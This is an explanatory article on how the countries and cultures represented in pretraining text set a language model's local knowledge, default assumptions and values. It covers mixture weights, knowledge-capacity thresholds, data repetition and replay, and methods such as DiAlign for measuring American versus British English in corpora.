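# How the Countries and Cultures in Pretraining Data Shape What a Language Model Knows and Assumes

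## What a default is and how shares of text could set it

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The training text comes mostly from the web, books and news, and some countries produce far more of it than others.

That imbalance matters for questions whose answers differ between countries. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, give the example of a wedding dress's colour, which is typically white in the United States but often red in China, Japan and India. A person asked about the colour with no country named either answers for the place they know or asks which country the speaker means. A model has no home country, and Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*,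 think users are unlikely to mention their nationality when they type a question. A model's default is the country it assumes when the question specifies none.

An obvious guess is that a model's default comes from its training text, so a model trained mostly on American writing will assume an American setting. If so, developers could change the default by changing the text.

### From raw text to an assistant

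Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers split a huge corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and rewards for doing a task well.

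*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which is less than 1% of the pretraining text. Its influence is out of proportion to its size, because it is the stage that shapes how the model replies to users.

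Developers can also change an existing model. In continued pretraining, they again train it to predict the next token, using more raw text, such as ten years of Kenyan newspapers. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, usually questions with answers.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model with low perplexity on Kenyan news may still assume another country when someone asks about school holidays without naming one.

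Developers have the most direct control over the mixture weight, which is the fraction of training text they draw from one source. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives the standard definition. Each source k gets a non-negative weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of drawing a text x is Σ w_k × p(x | source k). Developers can set a source's weight equal to its share of the available text, or make it higher or lower. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes that these proportions substantially affect the model's performance.

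Developers can change a country's share of the training text without deciding to, because they do not necessarily set weights by country. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web text into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, but not by country. It trained many small trial models on different mixes and used the results to choose the topic weights. The chosen mix raised science and software far above their natural share, and the team repeated some of the best-scoring text up to seven times. If American sites carry more of the high-scoring software text, giving software more weight also raises America's share.

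### Knowledge, defaults and values

People who say that a model is "American" may mean that it knows a lot about the United States, that it assumes the United States when nobody has named a country, or that its opinions resemble those of Americans. Studies often merge these traits, but a model can have one without the others.

A model can know a fact about a country without using it by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows this with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When the researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between capability (whether the model can answer) and propensity (what it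 assumes the question is about). Most benchmarks name the country in the question, so they test capability but don't show what the model assumes by default.

Sometimes the knowledge really is missing. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, asked about everyday customs and named the country each time. GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, got 81% right for the United States and 44% for Iran. Changing the default would do nothing for an Iranian user whose question the model cannot answer even with Iran in it. (Current models are much stronger, but the logic of the test hasn't changed.)

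Values need separate treatment because a country has no single correct opinion, even though it may have a single emergency number. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, though the issue is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore describe a country by the share of respondents in favour on each topic in a large international survey. They have the model imagine the replies of random survey respondents and check whether its shares rise and fall across topics with the country's. A model could do badly on this test even if it knew every Danish law and custom.

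The country a model assumes for facts is not a reliable guide to its values. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested 32 models on questions about laws, dates and measurements, and almost all leaned towards American answers even in other languages. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked for the opinions of a "typical person" and placed the replies on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their survey answers. The replies fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. The comparison is loose because the two studies differed in what they measured and how, but it shows that "Western" and "American" are not interchangeable. The developer's nationality is not a reliable guide either, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

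A model whose survey answers closely match a culture's may not follow that culture's norms when it writes. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model might give answers that favor respect for hierarchy on a questionnaire and then draft a blunt email to a boss.

### Language, country and culture

Researchers also often use a text's language as a stand-in for its country, because the language is easier to detect. This works fairly well for Danish or Japanese but not for French, which Mor-Lan and colleagues count as an official language in 29 countries, from Switzerland to Haiti. In Portuguese, a model could default to Brazil or Portugal, whose survey answers differ from each other as well as from American ones. The more recent test design in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) pairs English separately with Great Britain, Kenya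 and the United States, and Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

Culture, which Veselovsky and colleagues define as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a group of people, fits neither category neatly. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one language can hold many cultures and that one culture can use several languages, as in the Nordic countries. Its experiments use only English, also because a model that does badly on a Hindi question about India may be weak in Hindi. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-4 scored 53% on questions about Kenyan customs in English and 45% on the same questions in Swahili. More Swahili text might improve the model's Swahili without teaching it much about Kenya, and a good deal of writing about Kenya is in English.

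"Country" is also ambiguous. A Nairobi newspaper's report on an American election is Kenyan by origin and American by subject. The news collection that Mukherjee and colleagues use labels each article by origin, while a researcher who counts American and British spellings in a corpus measures something else. These choices can give quite different shares for the same text.

### Splitting an answer into two factors

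A short formula keeps the default apart from local knowledge. It adapts a theory by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, which concerns how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The theory treats each training document as the product of a hidden "concept": something first draws the concept at random, and the document's words then follow from it. Given a prompt, a model that has learned such text perfectly will weigh up which concepts could lie behind it and average its predictions over them. Xie and colleagues were not writing about countries, but a country can play the part of the concept. For countries c, the average is

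P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(c | question) × P(answer | c, question)

The first factor, P(c | question), is the default, or how far the model treats the question as one about country c. The second, P(answer | c, question), is local knowledge, or how likely the model is to give a particular answer if c is the country in question. A wrong answer can come from either factor. GPT-4o went wrong on the pumpkin because of the first, and GPT-4 went wrong on Iranian customs mostly because of the second.

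Mixture weights enter through Bayes' rule, which breaks up the first factor:

P(c | question) ∝ w_c × P(question | c)

Here w_c is the country's share of the training text, and P(question | c) is how likely those words are in text from that country. A country's influence on the answer therefore depends on its share of the *relevant* text. A country that produces a tenth of all writing but half of all writing about cricket will strongly influence the answer to a cricket question.

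### An invented example: the emergency number

Suppose a user asks for the emergency number and says nothing else. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of the relevant training text is American, 15% is British and 25% comes from other countries, each with a different emergency number. To exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, assume the model has learned every country's number perfectly, so that the second factor is 1 for the right number and 0 for the rest.

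The formula then gives 911 a probability of 60% and 999 a probability of 15%. A model that sampled answers in those proportions would give a British user the right number about one time in seven. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would output 911 every time, so a 60% share of the text would produce 100% of the answers and the British text would have no visible effect.

If the developers triple the weight of the British text, the amounts go from 60, 15 and 25 to 60, 45 and 25, and the shares become about 46%, 35% and 19%. The model's odds shift a great deal, but its answer is still 911. The British text would need more than four times its original weight to change the answer, because 60 is four times 15.

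| Training text and question | American | British | Other | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shares, no country named | 60% | 15% | 25% | 911 |
| British text tripled, no country named | 46% | 35% | 19% | 911 |
| British text at five times its weight, no country named | 38% | 47% | 16% | 999 |
| Natural shares, user adds "I am in Leeds" | 4% | 95% | 2% | 999 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

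At five times the weight, the model now answers 999 to everyone who leaves out their country, including Americans. It had already learned both numbers, so the extra weight has only moved the error from one group of users to another.

The last row leaves the training text unchanged and has the user say "I am in Leeds." It assumes, with another invented number, that this sentence is 100 times as likely in British text as in text from anywhere else. The sentence therefore multiplies the British side by 100, while tripling the British data multiplied it by 3. This is a larger effect than any plausible reweighting of a corpus would have, and it applies only to the user who needs it. Veselovsky and colleagues got large improvements by adding "I live in" and a country's name. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, had much of the same effect.

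Studies have observed parts of this example in real models. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that models' answers to survey questions were far more concentrated than people's, which fits earlier findings that models tend to converge on the most common answer. Researchers at a Polish university sent chatbots a series of messages from an imaginary user at growing risk of suicide. According to Scienceline, 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave emergency numbers for a different country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* lists wrong numbers among the biggest errors. Neither account traces the wrong numbers to training text, so the cause remains unclear.

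Real answers are also harder to interpret than invented ones, because countries can share them. Mor-Lan and colleagues report that a model answered 911 when asked in Spanish for the emergency number. That is wrong for Spain, which uses 112, but right for both Mexico and the United States, so we can't tell from the answer alone which of those two countries the model assumed. They therefore compare how often models give American answers (50% across their models) with how often those answers would be correct anyway (26%).

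The formula is idealised in other ways too. Xie and colleagues assume a model that fits its pretraining text exactly, and no real model does. A model may also make no assumption at all. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions about cities when the questions gave no cultural context, and other models list the answers for several countries. These behaviours probably come more from post-training than from the shares of countries in the corpus, and post-training could also shift the default directly.

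How well the formula describes real models therefore has to be tested. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) found that question-answering systems leaned towards the United States and India when a question gave no location, and guessed that this was because people ask about those places most. The finding fits the idea that shares of text set defaults, but confirming it would take an experiment that changes the shares. If shares do set defaults, researchers would also need to measure what a model loses elsewhere when developers give one country's text extra weight. Data selection may be unable to change the effects of post-training. It may also be unable to supply the everyday knowledge that, as Shen and colleagues observe, people in a culture share without writing it down, since reweighting only changes the shares of text that already exists.

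## Theory: how much text a fact needs and what extra weight costs

The emergency-number example assumed a model that knows every country's number perfectly, so extra weight for one country could only change the default. Real models have limited size and training text, so extra weight also affects which facts they learn.

### The weighted loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, to minimise a quantity called the loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Perplexity is the average loss turned back from a logarithm.) If L_c is the average loss on text from country c, training on a mixture minimises

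L = Σ_c w_c × L_c, with Σ_c w_c = 1

*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines a source's weight as its share of a fixed token budget, so a run of R tokens takes w_c × R of them from source c. Suppose the budget is 1 trillion tokens and developers raise Kenyan text from 1% to 10%. Kenyan text grows from 10 billion tokens to 100 billion, and everything else falls from 990 billion to 900 billion, a cut of 9%. A small country can therefore gain a lot of text while the others lose little, but raising Kenyan text to 50% would cut everything else by about half.

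Fewer tokens don't always mean less skill, partly because a source's weight sets both how much of the source the model sees and how strongly errors on it count. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw seven times as much general-knowledge text as maths. Making errors on maths count double, without adding maths text, raised the model's score on school maths problems from 28% to 39% and its general-knowledge score from 31.4% to 32.3%. The experiment tested subjects rather than countries, but the result suggests that developers could emphasise a country's text without cutting tokens from other sources.

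### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender. Because the values are random, the model cannot guess them, and the information in each is easy to calculate. Storing one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. A whole biography, excluding the name, takes about 47.6 bits.

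They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on these biographies and calculated from the models' predictions how many bits each had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a well-known fact can get thousands of exposures in a single pass through a corpus.

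For a model with one billion parameters, this gives

1 billion parameters × 2 bits = 2 billion bits

2 billion bits ÷ 47.6 bits ≈ 42 million biographies

With only 100 exposures per fact, the figure is 21 million.

Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter vary with the method. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) got about 3.6 by training on random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 in a different set-up. Across that range, a one-billion-parameter model could hold between 17 million and 76 million biographies.

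Estimates for real knowledge vary more. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

Even on the lower estimates, a large model should be able to store many facts about one country. Showing it each fact enough times is harder. If a biography takes 75 to 100 tokens, showing 42 million of them 1,000 times each would take 3 to 4 trillion tokens, which is more than half of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

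Other text in the training data can also reduce how much a model stores about a given set of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text "junk", which consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared. They kept the useful biographies at 100 exposures each, and the model stored only about a twentieth as much about them as it had without the junk. In the one-billion-parameter example, the number of biographies stored would fall from 21 million to about one million. Showing the useful biographies more often made up for most of the loss. The damage came from the variety of the junk rather than its volume, since junk about just 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm.

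When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the twentyfold loss shrank to twofold. A web address at the top of a page could have the same effect, because the model can learn which sources contain facts that come up again. Mukherjee and colleagues apply a similar idea to regional news. Much foreign news, though not junk, consists of names and details that seldom recur, and these could crowd out rare local facts as junk does.

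### The critical mixture weight

It would be natural to expect that a little Kenyan text teaches a model a little about Kenya. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a small share can teach almost nothing. They mixed invented biographies, reworded at each appearance, into a large collection of educational web pages. They then checked whether the model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". These are the results for a model with 70 million parameters, 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens:

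| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores about 0.4%, so at a 20% share the model had learned nothing. Gu and colleagues then trained it 16 times as long at that share, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero.

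Their explanation treats the model as a knapsack with limited room, which training fills with whatever lowers the total loss most. Let w be the biographies' mixture weight and p the frequency of one fact within them. Storing one more bit about that fact lowers the total loss by w × p. The same bit could instead improve predictions on web text, which lowers the total loss by (1 − w) × g(M). Here g(M) is the benefit of one more bit to web text in a model of capacity M. The fact is worth storing only if

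w × p > (1 − w) × g(M)

Web text has endless patterns to learn, but a model learns the most useful ones first, so g(M) falls as the model grows. In a small model, each bit of capacity is more useful for web text than for biographies, so the model stores no biographies. The biographies are all equally common, so they become worth storing at about the same model size, which makes accuracy jump.

This account fits the finding that longer training doesn't help, since repeating the same mixture doesn't change which use of a bit of capacity is better. It may also explain why extra exposures did help in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment. Their junk was random and rarely repeated, so it contained little to learn, whereas web text always contains another useful pattern.

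The critical weight rises with the number of facts that share it and falls as the model grows, so it is not fixed at 30%. From the usual relation between model size and loss, Gu and colleagues predicted that the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact would be proportional to 1/M^1.28, where M is model size. They measured an exponent of 1.15, which means a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

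If a data source contains too many facts for its weight in the training mix, removing some can help. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 20% of its training data. Gu and colleagues removed half the biographies but kept the share at 20%, so each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy on those rose to 37%. With real Wikipedia biographies, they added short summaries of just the name, birth date and occupation. When the summaries came to 30% of the length of the original text, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A developer with a limited weight for Kenyan text might therefore do better to repeat the most important facts often than to include every local article once.

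People write about some facts about a real country far more often than others, so a model's overall score on Kenya need not jump as Kenyan text gets more weight. The capital's name will clear the threshold at a tiny weight, but a county official's name may never clear it. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in existing models, where larger models in the same family could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears online.

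### From invented facts to customs and values

Capacity figures and thresholds are easiest to measure on invented biographies, because each fact has one right answer and can't be inferred from the others. Danish and Swedish customs, by contrast, overlap, so a model that has learned one set needs less capacity to learn the other. But even a large national corpus may rarely mention a custom, because people leave so much shared knowledge unwritten.

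Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds for calculating slopes and for picking the largest of 30 numbers, so thresholds can arise for simple skills as well as for names and dates. But both tasks have one correct answer, and none of these experiments measured opinions. It is hard to say what one bit of stored information about a country's values would be when its people disagree.

They didn't measure defaults either, so the following is a guess based on the knapsack argument. Even a small model should learn that most text is American, because that fact takes very little room to store and improves predictions on a huge number of documents. The names of Kenyan officials take more room and help with few documents. If this is right, making a model larger would add local knowledge without necessarily changing its default.

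### Repeating a small national corpus

Many countries don't have enough text to fill the weight that developers might want to give them. The number of passes through a corpus is

passes = w × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the corpus

A country with 1 billion tokens and a 5% weight in a run of 1 trillion tokens would need 50 passes.

Developers used to avoid repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Gains shrink quickly after about 16. They fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated corpus is worth. For U unique tokens and n passes, it is

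U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1)/15))]

For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, four passes are equivalent to about 3.7 billion new tokens, 16 passes to about 10.5 billion and 50 passes to about 15.4 billion, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 billion. The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises the exact wording and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind.

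Those models were trained only on repeated text, whereas a national corpus would normally be a small part of a mixture whose other text is new. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with more than 2,000 training runs, including some that mixed small amounts of German, French or Swahili with plentiful English. The best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20, because the new English text limited overfitting. With more passes, the loss on German text rose again.

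Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) got lower numbers in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*: three to four passes for Wikipedia and medical text, and five to six for maths. Their repeated text was much less scarce, making up at least a fortieth of the training tokens before any repetition. The two studies also differed in subject matter and training method, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. The Wikipedia result is probably the more relevant one for local knowledge, because encyclopaedias are dense with facts. When Li, Gu and colleagues held Wikipedia's total weight fixed and replaced new articles with repeated ones, the loss on Wikipedia text rose sharply beyond two passes. In a similar test with maths, repetition made little difference to the loss on news and scientific papers. Repeating a source therefore mostly reduces how much the model improves on that source,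 while how much it worsens on other sources depends on the repeated source's total weight.

Both teams measured how well models predict new text, not how well they recall facts. A fact that appears once in a national corpus gets only 20 exposures from 20 passes, far fewer than the 100 to 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Rewriting the text is one way to add exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li had another model write each biography in 40 different ways, and models trained on these versions stored nearly as many bits as models trained on varied templates. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite their earlier work, in which models that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could almost never answer questions about it.

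Developers can also accept lower-quality text. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the best 1% of a web collection with using the best 10%, and the larger set gave clearly better results by the end of training. For a small country, that might mean including forums and local notices as well as the national newspapers.

### Forgetting and replay

Developers who want a national model often start from an existing one and continue its pretraining on local text. This sets the weight of all the original text in the weighted loss to zero. Training then no longer penalises errors on that text, so updates that help with the new text can overwrite what the model learned from the old. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting sharp drop in earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

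In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on general web text and then continued training it on maths alone. Its average maths score rose from 9% to 33%, but its average on general tests fell from 53% to 41%. When they mixed general text back in and adjusted the proportions during training, the model scored 54% on the general tests and still got 33% on maths. An older method with fixed proportions scored 51% on the general tests and 29% on maths.

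Mixing in old text, called replay, gives the original sources a weight above zero again. The first portion tends to help most. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model trained on several bodies of text in turn had an average retained loss of 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the share of replay has an exponential effect on the part of the loss caused by the change of text.

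Including even 10% old data in the new training mix can reduce forgetting. Hu and colleagues use that share as a baseline, following *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), though their own method of choosing the mix led to less forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) selects from old and new examples together instead of fixing the share of each, and it matched or beat fixed replay.

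Replay can't add capacity to a model that is already full. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) continued training two small, mostly English models on Spanish. The model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but the one that had seen 17,000 had little spare capacity and lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, but this makes them poor starting points for national models, which need to add knowledge of a country.

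Developers of a national model may also have no access to the original training text. Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own replay text, which limited forgetting about as well as real pretraining text did. This method should preserve the old model's habits along with its knowledge, and those habits could include the country it assumes by default, though the researchers didn't test that.

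The order of training matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same amounts of general-knowledge and maths text. The model trained on maths last scored 37% on school maths problems, while the one trained on it first scored under 1%. Local text in a final stage could therefore have more influence than the same text spread through pretraining, but with a higher risk that the model forgets what it learned earlier.

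### Why a mixture tuned at one size can fail at another

Full training runs are too expensive to repeat with many different weights, so developers fit a curve to the results of small trial models like the Olmo 3 team's. Hu and colleagues describe a common form, in which the predicted loss on test i is

c_i + exp(Σ_k A_ik × w_k)

The constants c_i and A_ik come from the small runs, and developers choose the weights with the lowest predicted total.

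This method can lead to a bad weight when the full run repeats data that the trial run doesn't. In the earlier example, the country had 1 billion tokens and a 5% weight. A trial run of 10 billion tokens would use half of that corpus without repeating anything, while the full run would go through the whole corpus 50 times. A weight that looks excellent in the trial could therefore cause overfitting in the full run.

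The best weight also depends on model size. With 50 million German tokens, Sedova and colleagues found a best weight of 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Their larger models overfitted sooner but still predicted German better. Li, Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern when the total amount of training text stayed fixed. When the text grew in proportion to the model, larger models could use slightly more passes. Li, Gu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters the same in trial runs. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) uses small models only to shortlist repetition counts, which developers then test at the intended model size.

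Thresholds cause the opposite mistake, because a smooth curve fitted to small models can't predict a jump that none of them reached. A developer might train a small model on extra Kenyan text, see no improvement in its knowledge of Kenya and drop the idea, even though the full-sized model would have learned facts about the country from the same text.

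## Counting countries in training text and tracing answers to it

Nobody has measured each country's share of the training text for most models. Web pages rarely show where their authors live, so researchers infer the country from clues such as the page's language, spelling, web address, server location or place names. Any of these clues can point to the wrong country.

### Language

Many pretraining corpora begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly downloads billions of web pages. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2 to guess each page's main language. English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of more languages in a crawl from March, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts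 the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives each language's share of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of web pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| French | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

(The Russian page share comes from a slightly older count, and the Chinese one covers only simplified characters.)

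Relative to its number of speakers, German has more than 20 times as much of the crawl as Arabic.

The figure for English depends on what one counts. W3Techs (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.7%. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) accounts for sites that publish in several languages and puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. A one-line product page counts as much as a novel, so none of these figures is a share of tokens, as Mortazavi and colleagues point out for the first two kinds of count.

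Language detectors also make mistakes. Common Crawl reports that the best of eight detectors scored 60 out of 100 on a test made from real web text, far below its results on cleaner text. *Infini-News* (2026) ran two detectors over 1.36 billion news articles. One labeled 507 million articles as English and the other 521 million, a gap of about 3%. For Arabic, the counts were 32.1 million and 28.9 million, a gap of about 10%.

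Even so, a language's share of Common Crawl is a good predictor of how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back again. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share, so quality tended to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in share.

The share of training text in each language is a weak indicator of which countries the text comes from. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the Philippine web is mostly in English, so a count by language puts much of what Filipinos write online in the same category as text from the United States.

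### Web addresses, servers and place names

The last part of a web address often indicates a country, such as .de for Germany or .ke for Kenya. But in Common Crawl's figures for 2026, 45% of pages had addresses ending in .com or .net, which people in any country can use. European country endings accounted for 29.7% of pages and African ones for 0.6%. North American ones accounted for only 1.6%, because Americans rarely use .us. Counting pages by country ending would therefore make Europe appear to publish almost 19 times as much as North America.

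Counting every .com page as American would be wrong. Only 67.5% of .com sites are in English, according to W3Techs, and many of the English ones belong to companies outside the United States. Country endings can also mislead. Technology companies all over the world use .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla.

The crawler's route through the web also affects these shares. Pages ending in .uk made up 2.4% of the crawl in 2021, 0.8% in 2023 and 2.1% in 2024. The Brazilian and Australian shares fell and recovered in much the same way. The crawling was probably the cause, since all three countries are unlikely to have lost so many websites and regained them a year later. Common Crawl says that the number of pages it collects varies with its starting addresses, its schedule for revisiting pages and technical problems. A developer who used only crawls from 2023 would have unintentionally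 collected unusually little British text.

Server location is even less reliable. A Kenyan newspaper can rent space on a server in Ireland. Large websites keep copies of their pages in many countries to load faster, so the location a researcher sees may depend on where the researcher is.

Counting the places mentioned in a text measures what the text is about rather than where it comes from. A count of the word "Kenya" would include American safari brochures and miss a Nairobi school's letter to parents, which has no reason to name the country. This is a serious problem for studying defaults, because a model probably learns to assume a country from text that takes that country for granted, and a count of place names misses such text.

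Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by starting from a list of known publishers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) did this for state media. State media supplied 0.2% to 0.5% of the English pages in the 2013 to 2020 crawls of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, and they also appear in Chinese corpora. This method is more exact than the others, but it identifies a country for only a tiny share of the corpus.

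### American and British English

Spelling and word choice can help distinguish text from different countries that share a language. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. Some pairs differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and others in vocabulary, such as "apartment" and "flat". For each pair, they divided the American form's count in a corpus by the combined count of both forms.

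Pairs like these miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so Nayeem and Rafiei also developed a score called DiAlign. It works as follows:

1. Split the text into all its overlapping runs of two to five words. Drop the runs that contain names, along with those made up entirely of very common words such as "of the".
2. Look up how often each remaining run appears in American and in British books, using Google's counts. Call these frequencies f_A and f_B, and drop any run for which either is zero.
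3. Calculate log₂(f_A ÷ f_B). The result is positive if the run is more common in American books and negative if it is more common in British ones.
4. Multiply the size of that result by a weight, |f_A − f_B| ÷ (f_A + f_B), so that runs with similar frequencies count for little. Runs that contain one of the 1,813 pairs get extra weight.
5. Add up the American evidence and the British evidence separately. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals.

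Suppose a text has only two usable runs, neither of which contains one of the pairs. One is four times as common in American books, so it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the American side. The other is twice as common in British books, so it adds 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 to the British side. The American score is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.33), or 78%. This score measures how American the wording is, not how much of the text an American wrote.

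DiAlign labelled 93% of news passages correctly in a test with 750 from HuffPost's American news and 750 from the BBC's coverage of England, which is good evidence that it can distinguish American from English journalism. But Nayeem and Rafiei use British English as a reference partly because its conventions became established in the schools, courts and newspapers of India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand. A text with a high British score could come from any of those countries. American spelling doesn't prove American origin either, since people elsewhere use it too.

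All six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei examined leaned towards American English:

| Corpus | American spelling | American vocabulary | American on DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (mixed sources) | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 77% | 68% | 75% |

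(For RedPajama and Dolma, the researchers used samples.)

The American lead is large but not overwhelming, and smaller for vocabulary than for spelling. Some spellings are also unreliable signs of which country a text comes from. "Catalogue" and "dialogue", for instance, are still common in formal American writing.

Post-training data also leaned American. Across 21 public datasets with 11.6 million examples, 76.17% of the 28.9 million matching forms were American, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 65% to 90%. It was 81% in datasets of human preferences and datasets for training safe behaviour, compared with 76% in instruction-following datasets, the largest group. Post-training on such data is unlikely to correct an American lean from pretraining.

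### From the corpus to the model's own English

Nayeem and Rafiei next checked for the same lean inside models by comparing nine tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer from sample text, and strings that are common in the sample tend to get their own token. British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more tokens than the matching American words. British spellings took 3% to 5% more tokens than American ones in eight of the tokenizers, while the ninth, from an Italian model, showed no clear difference.

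A model can pick up another country's habits through its tokenizer. StableLM-2, from a British developer, splits all the test words exactly as GPT-4 does, and both models number the 100,256 tokens in their shared base vocabulary identically.

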